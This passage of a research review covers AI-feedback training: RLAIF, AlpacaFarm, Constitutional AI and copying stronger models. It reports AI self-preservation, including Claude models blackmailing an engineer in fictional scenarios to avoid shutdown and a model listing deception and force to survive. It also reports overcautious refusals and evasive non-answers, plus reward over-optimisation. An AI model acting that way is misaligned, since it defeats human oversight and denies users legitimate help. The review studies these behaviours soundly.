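A small model trained on a larger model's feedback might improve simply because the larger model is more capable. RLAIF would then be another way to learn from a stronger model, and Lee and colleagues note that fitting a reward model to AI labels can be seen as a form of distillation. They ran two further experiments that bear on this possibility.

In the first, they replaced the large critic with the smallest PaLM 2 model, which is the same size as the student. This critic agreed with people much less often, but raters still preferred the resulting student to SFT 68% of the time, compared with 71% with the large critic. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and after the length correction both figures are 59%.

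The second experiment did away with the labelled pairs and the reward model. A reward model learns from answers written before reinforcement learning begins, and as the student changes, its new answers look less and less like those. The researchers call this staleness. Their alternative, direct RLAIF, has the critic read each new answer during training and rate it from 1 to 10. The score is the average rating, weighted by the probability that the critic gives to each number:

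$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\, P(i \mid y, x).$$

If the critic assigns probabilities of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the score is 7.1. The researchers then rescale the score to between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward.

With the small critic, raters preferred the direct-RLAIF summaries to the SFT summaries 74% of the time, and to the same-size student's summaries more than 60% of the time. After correction for length, these rates were 65% and 56%. On helpfulness, the direct-RLAIF student beat SFT 66% of the time. In that run, the student started from the same checkpoint (saved set of parameters) that was used as the critic.

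The helpfulness run is the strongest evidence that a stronger teacher isn't the whole explanation. The student learned from scores that its starting version gave to its answers, guided by a short instruction to reward helpful and honest replies. It had no larger teacher, no other model's answers to copy and no human comparisons. The starting model must have been able to tell better answers from worse ones before it reliably wrote the better ones. The elicitation explanation predicts this and also fits Swamy and colleagues' finding that judging a summary is easier than writing one.

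This result doesn't rule out earlier help from a teacher. The model had already been instruction-tuned, and if the tuning data included good answers from people or larger models, the scores may have brought out what the model learned from that data rather than from pretraining. Lee and colleagues also don't report a length-corrected version of the 66%, although length made little difference in their other helpfulness results.

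Direct RLAIF also shows that a critic does not need to compare answers. The student still learned from contrasts, because the algorithm makes answers more probable when they score above the expected level and less probable when they score below it. If comparison matters, it may be because the student is trained on both better and worse answers, whether or not anyone ranks them in pairs.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that reward models trained on human preferences generalise poorly to unfamiliar inputs. Strong language models used as judges generalise better without extra training, but need much more compute to run. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a language model judges the student's answers during training, either individually or against each other. The judge and the student may start from the same base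 model.

### AlpacaFarm and the value of noisy labels

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulates human labelers so that researchers can develop training methods cheaply on AI labels and then repeat the promising ones with people. The student was LLaMA 7B, an open Meta model, after SFT on 10,000 instructions. It wrote pairs of answers to 10,000 more instructions, and crowdworkers and AI critics labelled the pairs separately. To evaluate a student, people or simulated labelers compared its answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

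GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%). But training on its labels gave different results from training on human labels. With human labels, students at first improved as their reward rose, then got worse as they began to exploit errors in the reward model, which is called over-optimisation. When GPT-4 both provided the labels and evaluated the students, this decline never appeared. A researcher who relied on that simulation would have trained for too long and picked the wrong method.

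Dubois and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was too consistent. They measured how often a single label departed from the majority of three others. The rate was 0.35 for people and only 0.10 for GPT-4. They therefore built a panel of 13 critics from different models and prompts, and flipped 25% of the panel's labels at random. If the panel prefers answer A with probability $p$, the flipped labels prefer it with probability

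$$0.75\,p + 0.25\,(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5\,p,$$

which is above one half whenever $p$ is. The flips leave the favourite unchanged on average but make each label less reliable, so a reward model fitted to a limited number of them contains more errors for the student to exploit. Over-optimisation then appeared in the simulation too. It was strongest with both the panel and the flips, and seemed to appear with the flips alone.

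With this noisier panel, the simulation ranked training methods almost as people did. The rank correlation across eleven systems was 0.98, where 1 means identical order. But these included GPT-4 and the untuned LLaMA, which are so far apart that almost any evaluator would order them correctly. Among the six systems that the researchers trained, the correlation was 0.94, which corresponds to one swap between neighbours. AI labels were therefore a good guide to which method works best, at least in this small set.

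AI labels were less effective than human labels for training the student. People preferred the SFT model's answers to Davinci003's 44% of the time. Reinforcement learning with PPO raised this to 55% with human labels and to 50% with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt. With the noisy panel's labels it reached only 43%, no better than SFT, although PPO trained this way had gained about ten points when measured by the simulated evaluator. Such false gains can occur when the critic and the evaluator share the same preferences.

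The consistent GPT-4 labels thus produced about half as much improvement as the human labels. The five-point gap is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Label noise can't explain it either, because the human labels were noisier. The human labels seem to have contained information about the crowdworkers' preferences that GPT-4's labels lacked, as the new-information explanation predicts.

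The information in the human labels may not have been very valuable, however. The same pool of crowdworkers supplied the training labels and judged the students, which gave the student trained on their labels an advantage. The crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers, and PPO more than doubled the average length. They even rated the 7-billion-parameter PPO student slightly above ChatGPT, whose answers the researchers had limited in length. Dubois and colleagues don't believe the small model was really better. Some of the five points may therefore reflect a closer match to these raters' preferences.

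### A newer test, and what cleaning the labels does

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used the same summary and dialogue datasets as Lee and colleagues, but with GPT-4o as the critic. They trained the student, Alibaba's small open model Qwen2.5-3B, with DPO instead of reinforcement learning. The evaluator was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, so that no GPT model judged students trained on GPT labels. The win rates are against the SFT model, on test sets of about 4,000 prompts.

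| Source of the preference labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| People, original labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| People, labels corrected by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On summaries, the choice of labeler made almost no difference, which agrees with the 2024 result. On dialogue, only the corrected labels clearly improved on SFT. GPT-4o's labels brought no improvement, and the original human labels brought hardly any.

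The researchers corrected the human labels without any new human judgement. They trained a reward model on all the labels, then flipped the ones it disagreed with, which changed 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. On dialogue, this raised the win rate by 4.7 points, while the difference between GPT-4o and the original human labels was 1.8 points. Noise apparently hid much of the human labels' value, so whether human labels nearly tie with AI labels or clearly beat them can depend on which labels were cleaned and by whom. The paper's main comparison uses the corrected labels as its human baseline.

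In the dialogue experiment, the researchers used the answers that people had preferred in the same dataset for SFT. The student had therefore already learned from part of the human labels before DPO began, even in the run with GPT-4o's labels. This probably left less for any preference labels to add, so the 49.2% doesn't measure how well AI labels work without human labels.

Studies with different designs have found different results from mixing AI and human labels. If each kind contained useful information that the other lacked, a reward model trained on both should do better. Lee and colleagues tested this on summaries and found no benefit. The student trained on the mixture beat SFT 71% of the time, against 74% for the one trained on human labels alone, and neither did better when the two were compared directly. The AI labels may have added nothing new to the human ones, or their errors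 may have offset whatever they added.

Choosing which pairs people label seems to work better. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues sent people 6 to 7% of the pairs, chosen because GPT-4o had probably labelled them wrongly. The resulting students reached 58.1% on dialogue and 62.3% on summaries, compared with 52.5% and 59.8% when the same number of human labels went to random pairs. Their method also discards doubtful labels, so the human labels don't account for all of the gain. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise got better reward models by choosing a human or AI label for each pair than by using only one kind. However, Lee and colleagues' results showed that a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better student.

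### What equal win rates establish

The 2024 tie shows that a small PaLM 2 student can please the average rater on short summaries and helpful chat without human preference labels. The students trained on AI and human labels may still behave differently.

A forced ranking doesn't show how often raters saw a real difference. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a small group of non-expert raters compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and could declare a tie. The trained model won 50.7% of the comparisons and lost 8.7%, and about 41% were ties. If the raters had been forced to choose and had split the ties evenly, the win rate would have been 71%, the same as RLAIF's on summaries. A 71% win rate can therefore mean that raters saw an improvement on most prompts or on only about half of them.

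Similarly, a head-to-head result of 50% can mean that the answers are so alike that raters choose at random, or that each student is clearly better on half of the prompts. Agreement among the raters would distinguish these cases. Three raters choosing at random would be unanimous a quarter of the time, whereas they would nearly always be unanimous if one answer were always clearly better. Lee and colleagues report reasonable agreement among their raters, but they measured it on whole rankings that included SFT answers, so some of it could come from raters who agreed only that the SFT answer was worst.

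When the researchers read the summaries themselves, they found many pairs similar but noticed some differences. The RLHF student sometimes invented plausible details. One of its summaries gave the poster's age as 20, which the original post neither stated nor implied. The RLAIF student seemed less prone to this but wrote less fluently, with run-on sentences and stock endings such as "How do I get over this?" when the poster had asked no such question. It also made factual errors, such as summarizing a post about a 5,000-kronor computer and a monitor for about 2,000 kronor as being about a 7,000-kronor computer. A blind comparison of 70 examples showed no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, so these patterns may not hold in general. If they do, developers who care most about accuracy would choose a different student from those who care most about style, even though raters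 liked both equally.

Average win rates are least informative about rare prompts. Suppose two students are evenly matched, except that one always gives the worse answer to the 1% of prompts that ask about medical emergencies. Its head-to-head win rate falls from 50% to 49.5%, a change too small for any of these experiments to detect.

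## What did Constitutional AI replace, and what did it leave to people?

Constitutional AI is a method for training a harmless assistant without human labels about harm. Anthropic introduced it in 2022, and Lambert credits it with starting the wider use of AI feedback. A model that applies a written list of principles replaces the people who compared answers for harmfulness. People still wrote the principles and supplied much else.

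### How the method works

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) began with an assistant trained by RLHF only to be helpful. Such a model tends to go along with harmful requests. In the first stage, the assistant corrected its own answers to red-team prompts, which are meant to bait a model into harmful behaviour.

In their example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then append an instruction to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer. The assistant writes that the break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When the researchers append a second instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, the assistant advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble. The researchers pair this new answer with the original question and discard the steps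 in between.

Each principle consists of an instruction to criticise a response and an instruction to revise it. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, many of them nearly the same, and drew one at random for each of four rounds of revision. The first round usually removed most of the harm, and later rounds changed little. In a sample about stealing from a grocery store, the second criticism contained no objections. The fourth, based on a principle about young children, was that talk of legality might be too intense for them.

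The assistant's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were mostly better anyway. With large models, skipping the criticism and asking directly for a revision worked almost as well. So the assistant could improve an answer when told to make it harmless, even without correctly identifying what was wrong with it.

The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model, rather than the assistant, on the revised answers from all four rounds. They added ordinary answers from the helpful assistant to keep the new model useful. They call the result SL-CAI, where SL stands for supervised learning.

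In the second stage, SL-CAI writes two answers to each red-team prompt and a critic judges which is better. The critic's prompt contains the conversation, the two answers labelled (A) and (B), and one of 16 further principles, again drawn at random. One principle is to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The critic's probabilities for "A" and "B" become a fractional label, as in the later Google experiments with PaLM 2. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model, which they call a preference model, on a mix of these labels and human comparisons for helpfulness. They then used it to train SL-CAI further with reinforcement learning, producing the final model, RL-CAI.

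Constitutional AI also tested a feedback model that reasons before choosing between answers. After writing out its reasoning, the model nearly always gave one answer a probability close to 1, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which turned a label of 0.97 into 0.60. Without the limit, the model trained on these labels learned to give more extreme answers.

### The human input that remained

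| Input | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness comparisons | None | 182,831 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | None |
| Red-team prompts for both stages | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Helpfulness prompts for the first stage | 135,296 | None |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | None | 965,442 |
| Principles | 16 for revising, 16 for comparing | None |
| Worked examples of revising and comparing | A handful, written or chosen by the researchers | None |

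The table leaves out the starting assistant, which had been trained on human helpfulness comparisons. This assistant wrote the first drafts, criticisms, revisions and ordinary helpful answers, so the whole first stage depends on earlier RLHF. Bai and colleagues expected that extensive prompting of a pretrained model could replace human helpfulness labels too, but they left that to future work.

In the version without reasoning, the critic had not been preference-tuned, so its standard of harm can only have come from its pretraining text, the principles and the worked examples. This makes it a cleaner case of replacing human preference labels than most later experiments, which use a finished chatbot as the critic.

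People also gave feedback by reading sample answers and rewording the principles used in training. After too much reinforcement learning, RL-CAI became harsh with users or ended its answers with stock reassurance that they were valued and cared for. The researchers noticed this and rewrote some principles to steer the critic away from accusatory or overreacting replies, which seemed to help.

### How RL-CAI compared with RLHF

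Before training anything, Bai and colleagues tested whether models could recognise the better of two answers, using 438 comparisons that the researchers had written and ranked themselves. Models already chose correctly on more than 90% of the 221 older comparisons, so the researchers added 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harm, including some where an evasive answer is the worse choice. Preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels did best. Pretrained models came close when they reasoned first, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would catch up. Because correct answers were defined by the researchers' own rankings, the test shows that a model can apply its designers' judgement to new cases, but not that its choices match what the public wants.

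For the main test, crowdworkers talked with pairs of models and chose the better answer at each turn. Bai and colleagues used about 18,000 of these choices to calculate Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. They tested the two constitutional models alongside two RLHF models, one trained only on human helpfulness labels and one on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

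RL-CAI was the most harmless of the four models, with little loss of helpfulness. The RLHF model trained with both kinds of label came second, SL-CAI third and the purely helpful model last. SL-CAI was also less helpful than either RLHF model. Training on revised answers alone therefore produced only part of the gain in harmlessness, and the stage with comparisons produced the rest, as expected if the comparison explanation is right. But that stage also added the human helpfulness comparisons and far more training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of comparing.

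The result is harder to interpret because the crowdworkers were told that, if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that engaged with the request and explained its objection over one that evaded it. The people who supplied the earlier harmlessness labels had no such instruction and tended to reward evasion, which the RLHF model learned from their labels. When asked about the best career path for a woman, the RLHF model replied that it was unable to respond, while RL-CAI gave ordinary career advice.

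The human-label model was thus trained to one standard and tested by another, and the training labels and test choices came from different companies' workers. The model's harmlessness rating fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect this was because it was growing more evasive. On a separate measure, a score from 0 to 4 that predicts how successful a red-teamer would be, both RL-CAI and the human-label model became steadily less harmful during training. Bai and colleagues also compared sample answers, and described RL-CAI with reasoning as similarly harmless to the human-label model and much less evasive.

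So the ratings don't establish that AI labels about harm are better than human ones. Testing that would require new human labels collected under the new instruction. The ratings do show how cheaply a developer can change the target. When Anthropic changed its mind about evasion, it could state its new view in a few sentences instead of paying for tens of thousands of new comparisons.

### One general principle or many specific ones

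The 2022 principles name particular harms such as racism and crime. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, asked whether a model needs such a list or can work out the details from one general idea. They studied subtler behaviour than toxic language. Their helpful RLHF model, for example, answered a question about protecting something essential to its survival by listing secrecy, deception and force. (They make no claim that the model wants anything, only that it produces such statements.)

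"Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI" compared two constitutions. One had four specific principles for each of five traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation, self-replication and a self-identity, and a tendency to seek risk. The other had nine wordings of a single idea, that the answer should be best for humanity.

In one tightly controlled comparison, they had the same critic label the same pairs of answers to the same questions under each constitution, then trained a preference model on each set of labels. They tested both models on about 1,000 questions per trait, each with a harmless answer and a risky one. The model trained with the specific principles did slightly better on average, though the two were almost level on some traits. The model trained with the general principle did worst on self-identity, where it favoured the harmless answer only about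 60% of the time. An AI's claim to an identity of its own has no obvious bearing on the good of humanity, so the general principle gave the critic little guidance.

The order reversed on ordinary harmlessness, where the general principle gave the more accurate preference model on 500 pairs that four crowdworkers had agreed on. Neither constitution mentioned toxic language or crime, so the general principle evidently covered harms that nobody had listed. It worked on the subtler traits only with a large model, however, since preference models of up to 52 billion parameters mostly failed on them with the same training data that the 175-billion-parameter model succeeded with.

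Kundu and colleagues then trained students by reinforcement learning. With human helpfulness comparisons added, the general principle produced a student about as helpful as RL-CAI and nearly as harmless. A student trained with no human comparisons in its reward matched RL-CAI's harmlessness after 250 steps, then grew evasive and less helpful. The human helpfulness labels apparently prevented this in the first student, though AI helpfulness labels might have done the same.

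The instruction about evasion reversed the same student's ranking. That student was the least harmful of the three on the 0-to-4 score, but late in training the crowdworkers, who had the instruction, rated it below the others on harmlessness.

A general principle also leaves more for the model to decide. Both students trained on it declined to take a position on almost anything. When one was asked whether it would say that we should welcome immigrants, it replied that an AI system shouldn't express opinions on such issues, although the constitution contains no rule about politics. Kundu and colleagues consider it a serious drawback that a very short constitution leaves normative questions to an opaque model, and they conclude that specific principles still give finer control.

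### Constitutions since 2022

Small models gain less from the method. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated it on Meta's Llama 3-8B, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. The success rate of attacks fell by 40.8%, but helpfulness scores fell by 9.8%, a trade-off much like the one seen with RLHF for harmlessness. The final model also showed signs of model collapse, the loss of variety and quality that can occur when a model trains on its own output. Zhang suspects that a small model's revisions are not good enough to learn from, which would fit the ceiling that the elicitation account predicts.

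Other developers have put different principles in the constitution. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reports that the makers of Apertus drew theirs from Swiss constitutional values. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used a constitutional method to give three open models 11 different personas, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones. The malevolent persona is evidence that the constitution's text affects the critic's judgments, because a critic that applied only its own idea of a good answer would not produce a malevolent assistant.

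Anthropic has moved away from short lists of principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and states that the text directly shapes that behaviour. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported the change as a shift from rules to follow towards teaching the model how to think. Researchers who broke the constitution into its parts counted 211 separate values. Its listed authors include several Claude models, so even the principles are no longer purely human work.

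Anthropic also uses the text differently now. In 2022 the student trained only on answers and labels produced with the help of the principles, not on the principles themselves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training on the content of the constitution and the reasons behind it. This was a response to Claude models sometimes behaving badly in fictional scenarios where they acted on their own, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the earlier safety training had been ordinary chat, and it didn't carry over to these scenarios.

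The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training on similar scenarios. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of them, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Next, they added an instruction of about 75 words when generating the answers, telling the assistant to think carefully about its role, be transparent and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training the student model on the answers. Finally, they tried a quite different kind of data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Claude drafted this advice, then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution.

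| Training data | Misaligned behaviour, average of three tests |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 15% |
| The same, with answers written under the instruction | About 3% |
| The same, with roughly three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, with 1/28 as much data as the row above | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, without the final rewrite | 19% |

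Every transcript behind the 15% figure shows the right action. The better answers also explain why it is right, and Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrations alone are often not enough. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in three small experiments with open models of about 4 billion parameters, one of which used a rule for formatting answers rather than an ethical question.

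In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the documents was written to target blackmail scenarios. In related runs, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. They worked mostly with small and mid-sized Claude models on Anthropic's own tests, and they say they don't fully understand why the documents work.

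### Where the information went

The 16 principles for comparing answers, about 350 words in total, replaced tens of thousands of human labels. The student still learned from 182,831 labels, because the critic used the principles to compare answers. The method is therefore consistent with the comparison explanation, but it changes where the content of the comparisons comes from.

If the elicitation explanation is right, a few words should be enough to guide the critic. Under one principle, the best answer is the one closest to what someone like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might say. This would mean almost nothing to a reader who had never heard of either man, but the critic can use it because its pretraining included a great deal of text by and about them. Bai and colleagues also found that using more principles made no significant difference to how harmless the revised answers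 were, which is what one would expect if the principles all point to much the same knowledge. However, they tested this only for the first stage, and they measured harmlessness with a preference model trained on human labels.

A defender of the new-information explanation can reply that people now supply the information through the principles. Somebody had to choose Gandhi and not a tyrant. Picking one character out of a thousand takes only about ten yes-or-no answers, but pretraining can't supply them because it covers all thousand characters. Kutasov and colleagues give an example. They think Claude fell back on what it had read about AIs, much of it science fiction in which the AI turns on people, and they found more misbehaviour when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The model had learned more than one idea of how an AI behaves, and training determined which one it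 followed. They also describe the constitution as new knowledge that they want to teach.

This reply risks explaining too much, since any text a developer writes contains some information. It can be tested where people want behaviour that general goodwill doesn't imply, as in the self-identity result. When the critic was told only to favour the good of humanity, training on its labels barely produced the desired behaviour, and principles written for that trait worked better. For common kinds of harm, the general instruction was enough. The amount of human information needed seems to depend on how far the desired behaviour departs from what a model trained on a large amount of text would already treat as good.

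An experimenter could separate the effect of the constitution from that of the critic by having the same critic label the same pairs of responses three times, once with the constitution, once with a bare question such as "which answer is better?", and once with an unrelated text of equal length. Repeating this with a weaker and a stronger critic would show how much the constitution and the critic each contribute. If the student trained on the bare-question labels were equally harmless, its harmlessness would come from the critic's own defaults. In the main experiments of Bai and colleagues and of Kundu and colleagues, the critic always had a principle to apply. Kundu and colleagues' comparison of two constitutions is the closest to this test. It shows that the choice of constitution matters, but not how the critic would perform without one.

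*Teaching Claude Why* compares training with and without the text, using written answers instead of comparisons. The scenarios were of the same kind and the researchers kept only good behaviour in both runs, so the main difference was the 75-word instruction. Training without it cut misaligned behaviour by 7 points, and adding it cut another 12. The short text evidently drew out something that the model's default answers lacked. That need not have come from pretraining, because the model had already been through Anthropic's earlier safety training. Dropping the final rewrite from the advice data had an even larger effect, but this removed both the constitution and a second pass over the answer, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

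Letting the model write the rules is another way to test the human contribution. *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that a model stated the principles it applies to risky requests and then learned to follow them more closely, without refusing more harmless requests. That kind of consistency apparently doesn't require human-written rules, but the result doesn't show that the model's own rules are good. If the model had already been through preference tuning, its rules may also repeat what people taught it.

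People write the principles in a constitution, but the wording is a poor guide to how training on them will change a model. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, trained four open base models on one value at a time with DPO or SFT, and measured how this changed the models' adherence to the other values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted these side effects (correlation 0.05). Similarity between the model's internal activations when it applied the values predicted them much better (0.45). A program scored the similarity of the descriptions, and a thoughtful person might predict the effects better. Even so, someone who adds a sentence to a constitution can't safely infer its effects from the wording, and has to train the model to find out.

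## Can copying a stronger model's answers equal the gains from preference tuning?

Copying a stronger model's answers could equal the gains from preference tuning on the usual chat tests of 2023 and 2024. Sharma and colleagues found that open models fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers did as well as or better than models that copied a weaker teacher and then learned from GPT-4's preference labels. They tested only AI labels and AI evaluators, and they give a good reason why the result may not hold for human feedback.

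### The recipe of 2023

In 2023, human preference data was scarce outside the large companies, so developers of open chatbots often used OpenAI models instead. They trained a base model on answers from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, then preference-tuned it on labels from the stronger GPT-4.

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) applied this recipe to Mistral 7B, an open base model. For SFT they used UltraChat, which contains 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5. A student trained on all of it made capitalisation mistakes and began answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. The researchers cleaned the data and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

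The labels came from the dataset described in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). For each of about 64,000 prompts, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with written reasons. Tunstall and colleagues used the answer with the highest average score as the preferred answer and one of the other three, picked at random, as the rejected answer, then trained with DPO.

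The resulting model, Zephyr-7B, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 marks answers to two-part questions from 1 to 10. Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model ten times its size that was trained on a lot of human feedback, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, the test with 805 instructions, GPT-4 preferred Zephyr's answers to Davinci003's 90.6% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the Llama model.

Cui and colleagues tuned a 13-billion-parameter student with PPO, which raised its average win rate on three chat tests from 52.9% to 69.7%. In a sample of 266 comparisons, human judges gave the tuned student an average win rate of 64.3%, close to the 67.3% from GPT-4's judgments of the same sample. The reward model had also learned from several datasets of human preferences, so this gain doesn't come from AI labels alone.

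Tunstall and colleagues also tested which stage of the recipe mattered.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback, without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on GPT-3.5 dialogues | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same SFT, then more SFT on UltraFeedback's top-scored answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| The same SFT, then one pass of DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| The same SFT, then three passes of DPO (Zephyr-7B) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

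"Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment" concluded that preference learning was critical to the model's results. One pass of DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 0.4 points, well within the standard error of about 1.2, but three passes improved scores on both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. SFT on the top-scored answers made the student worse, which looks like strong evidence against copying because those were the best answers in the dataset.

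The best of four randomly chosen models is often not very good. If every model in the pool was equally likely to be drawn, GPT-4 wrote one of the four answers for only 24% of prompts, and neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 wrote any of them for 57%. So the student was probably often copying a model weaker than its first teacher. DPO can still use such answers, because it only needs one answer in a pair to be better than the other. The Zephyr paper didn't test what would happen if GPT-4 wrote every answer.

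### GPT-4 as the teacher

Sharma and colleagues tested this with prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, in which GPT-3.5 had written the answers. They kept about 46,000 single-turn conversations and cut each to at most 512 tokens, including the prompt. Early 2023 versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude then answered the same prompts. The base models came from five open families: Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek.

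They trained each base model in three ways:

- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the other 90%, with GPT-4 choosing between a GPT-3.5 answer and one from the student.
- SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

In the DPO runs, using only a tenth of the prompts for SFT did little harm to performance. When the researchers trained Llama 7B on increasing amounts of data, it improved quickly at first and then hardly at all. They scored every student on AlpacaEval, whose instructions did not overlap with the training prompts. They also ran the comparison with Claude instead of GPT-4 as teacher, critic and evaluator.

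Preference tuning helped greatly after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. Win rates could rise by more than 10 points with either critic. The one exception was Llama 7B with GPT-4's labels, which improved much less. From these figures alone, a developer would conclude that AI feedback is well worth the effort.

SFT on GPT-4's answers, which used no preference comparisons, matched or beat the full pipeline for every base model. SFT on Claude's answers did the same when Claude was the critic and evaluator.

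The researchers then replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the teacher in the pipeline. They trained the student on GPT-4's answers to 10% of the prompts, then ran DPO on pairs of one GPT-4 answer and one student answer, labelled by GPT-4. The SFT stage produced a much better student than before, but after DPO the student was little or no better than one trained by SFT alone on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. With Claude as both teacher and labeller and Llama 7B as the student, the full pipeline did worse than SFT alone.

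Preference tuning helped when the critic was better than the teacher. The paper's abstract attributes the gains "virtually entirely" to this mismatch, while the main text says only that it may explain part of them. The more cautious claim is better supported. Training on GPT-4's answers could produce the same score, but when the student trained on GPT-3.5's answers, it got GPT-4's judgement only through the preference labels.

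The result is evidence against the comparison explanation, which predicts that students that only copy will fall short. As the better-answers explanation predicts, students that had never seen GPT-4's choices did as well as preference-tuned ones, even though the test favoured preference tuning by using GPT-4 as both critic and evaluator.

Although both methods used the same prompts, SFT got far more information from GPT-4 per prompt. For SFT, GPT-4 wrote a whole answer, often hundreds of tokens long, while for preference tuning it only chose between two answers, which conveys at most one bit. A developer may not mind this, because a choice isn't necessarily cheaper to buy than an answer. If the prompt is 100 tokens and each answer is 300, GPT-4 has to read 700 tokens to choose between two answers, but reads 100 and writes 300 to produce one. Which costs more depends on the relative price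 of reading and writing. But the experiment can't show that a model learns more from copying answers than from choices when both carry the same amount of information.

### Why copying can win

Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a bandit problem, a simple model in which an agent picks from a fixed set of actions, each with a reward. Here the actions are possible answers to one prompt.

Suppose there are four answers, with true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The student usually gives the worst one, and the teacher usually gives one of the best two. SFT on enough of the teacher's answers brings the student to the teacher's probabilities, and so to the teacher's average reward of 2.15. Preference tuning starts from the student's probabilities. The best solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each one by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the learned reward, and rescales them to add up to one.

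With $\beta = 1$, for example, the answer with reward 2 gets a weight of $0.09 \times e^2 \approx 0.67$. The four weights add up to 2.28, so that answer's new probability is 0.29.

| True reward of the answer | Student | Teacher | Student tuned with β = 1 | Student tuned with β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
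| 3 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Average reward | 0.51 | 2.15 | 1.20 | 2.84 |

Preference tuning with $\beta = 1$ more than doubles the student's average reward but leaves it far below the teacher's. With $\beta = 0.25$, the student's average reward exceeds the teacher's. These results suggest but don't establish that the developer only has to choose a small $\beta$.

That works only if the learned reward is right, including for an answer that the student gives once in a hundred attempts. Only about 2% of pairs of student answers include that answer. If it never appears in the labelled pairs, and the reward model therefore scores it no higher than the worst answer, the student's average true reward can't rise above 2 however small $\beta$ is, and copying does better. Errors in the learned reward also matter more as $\beta$ falls. Suppose the reward model gives a score of 3 to the answer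 with a true reward of 1, perhaps because it is long and sounds confident. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.25 then leaves the average true reward at about 1.1, instead of raising it to 2.84.

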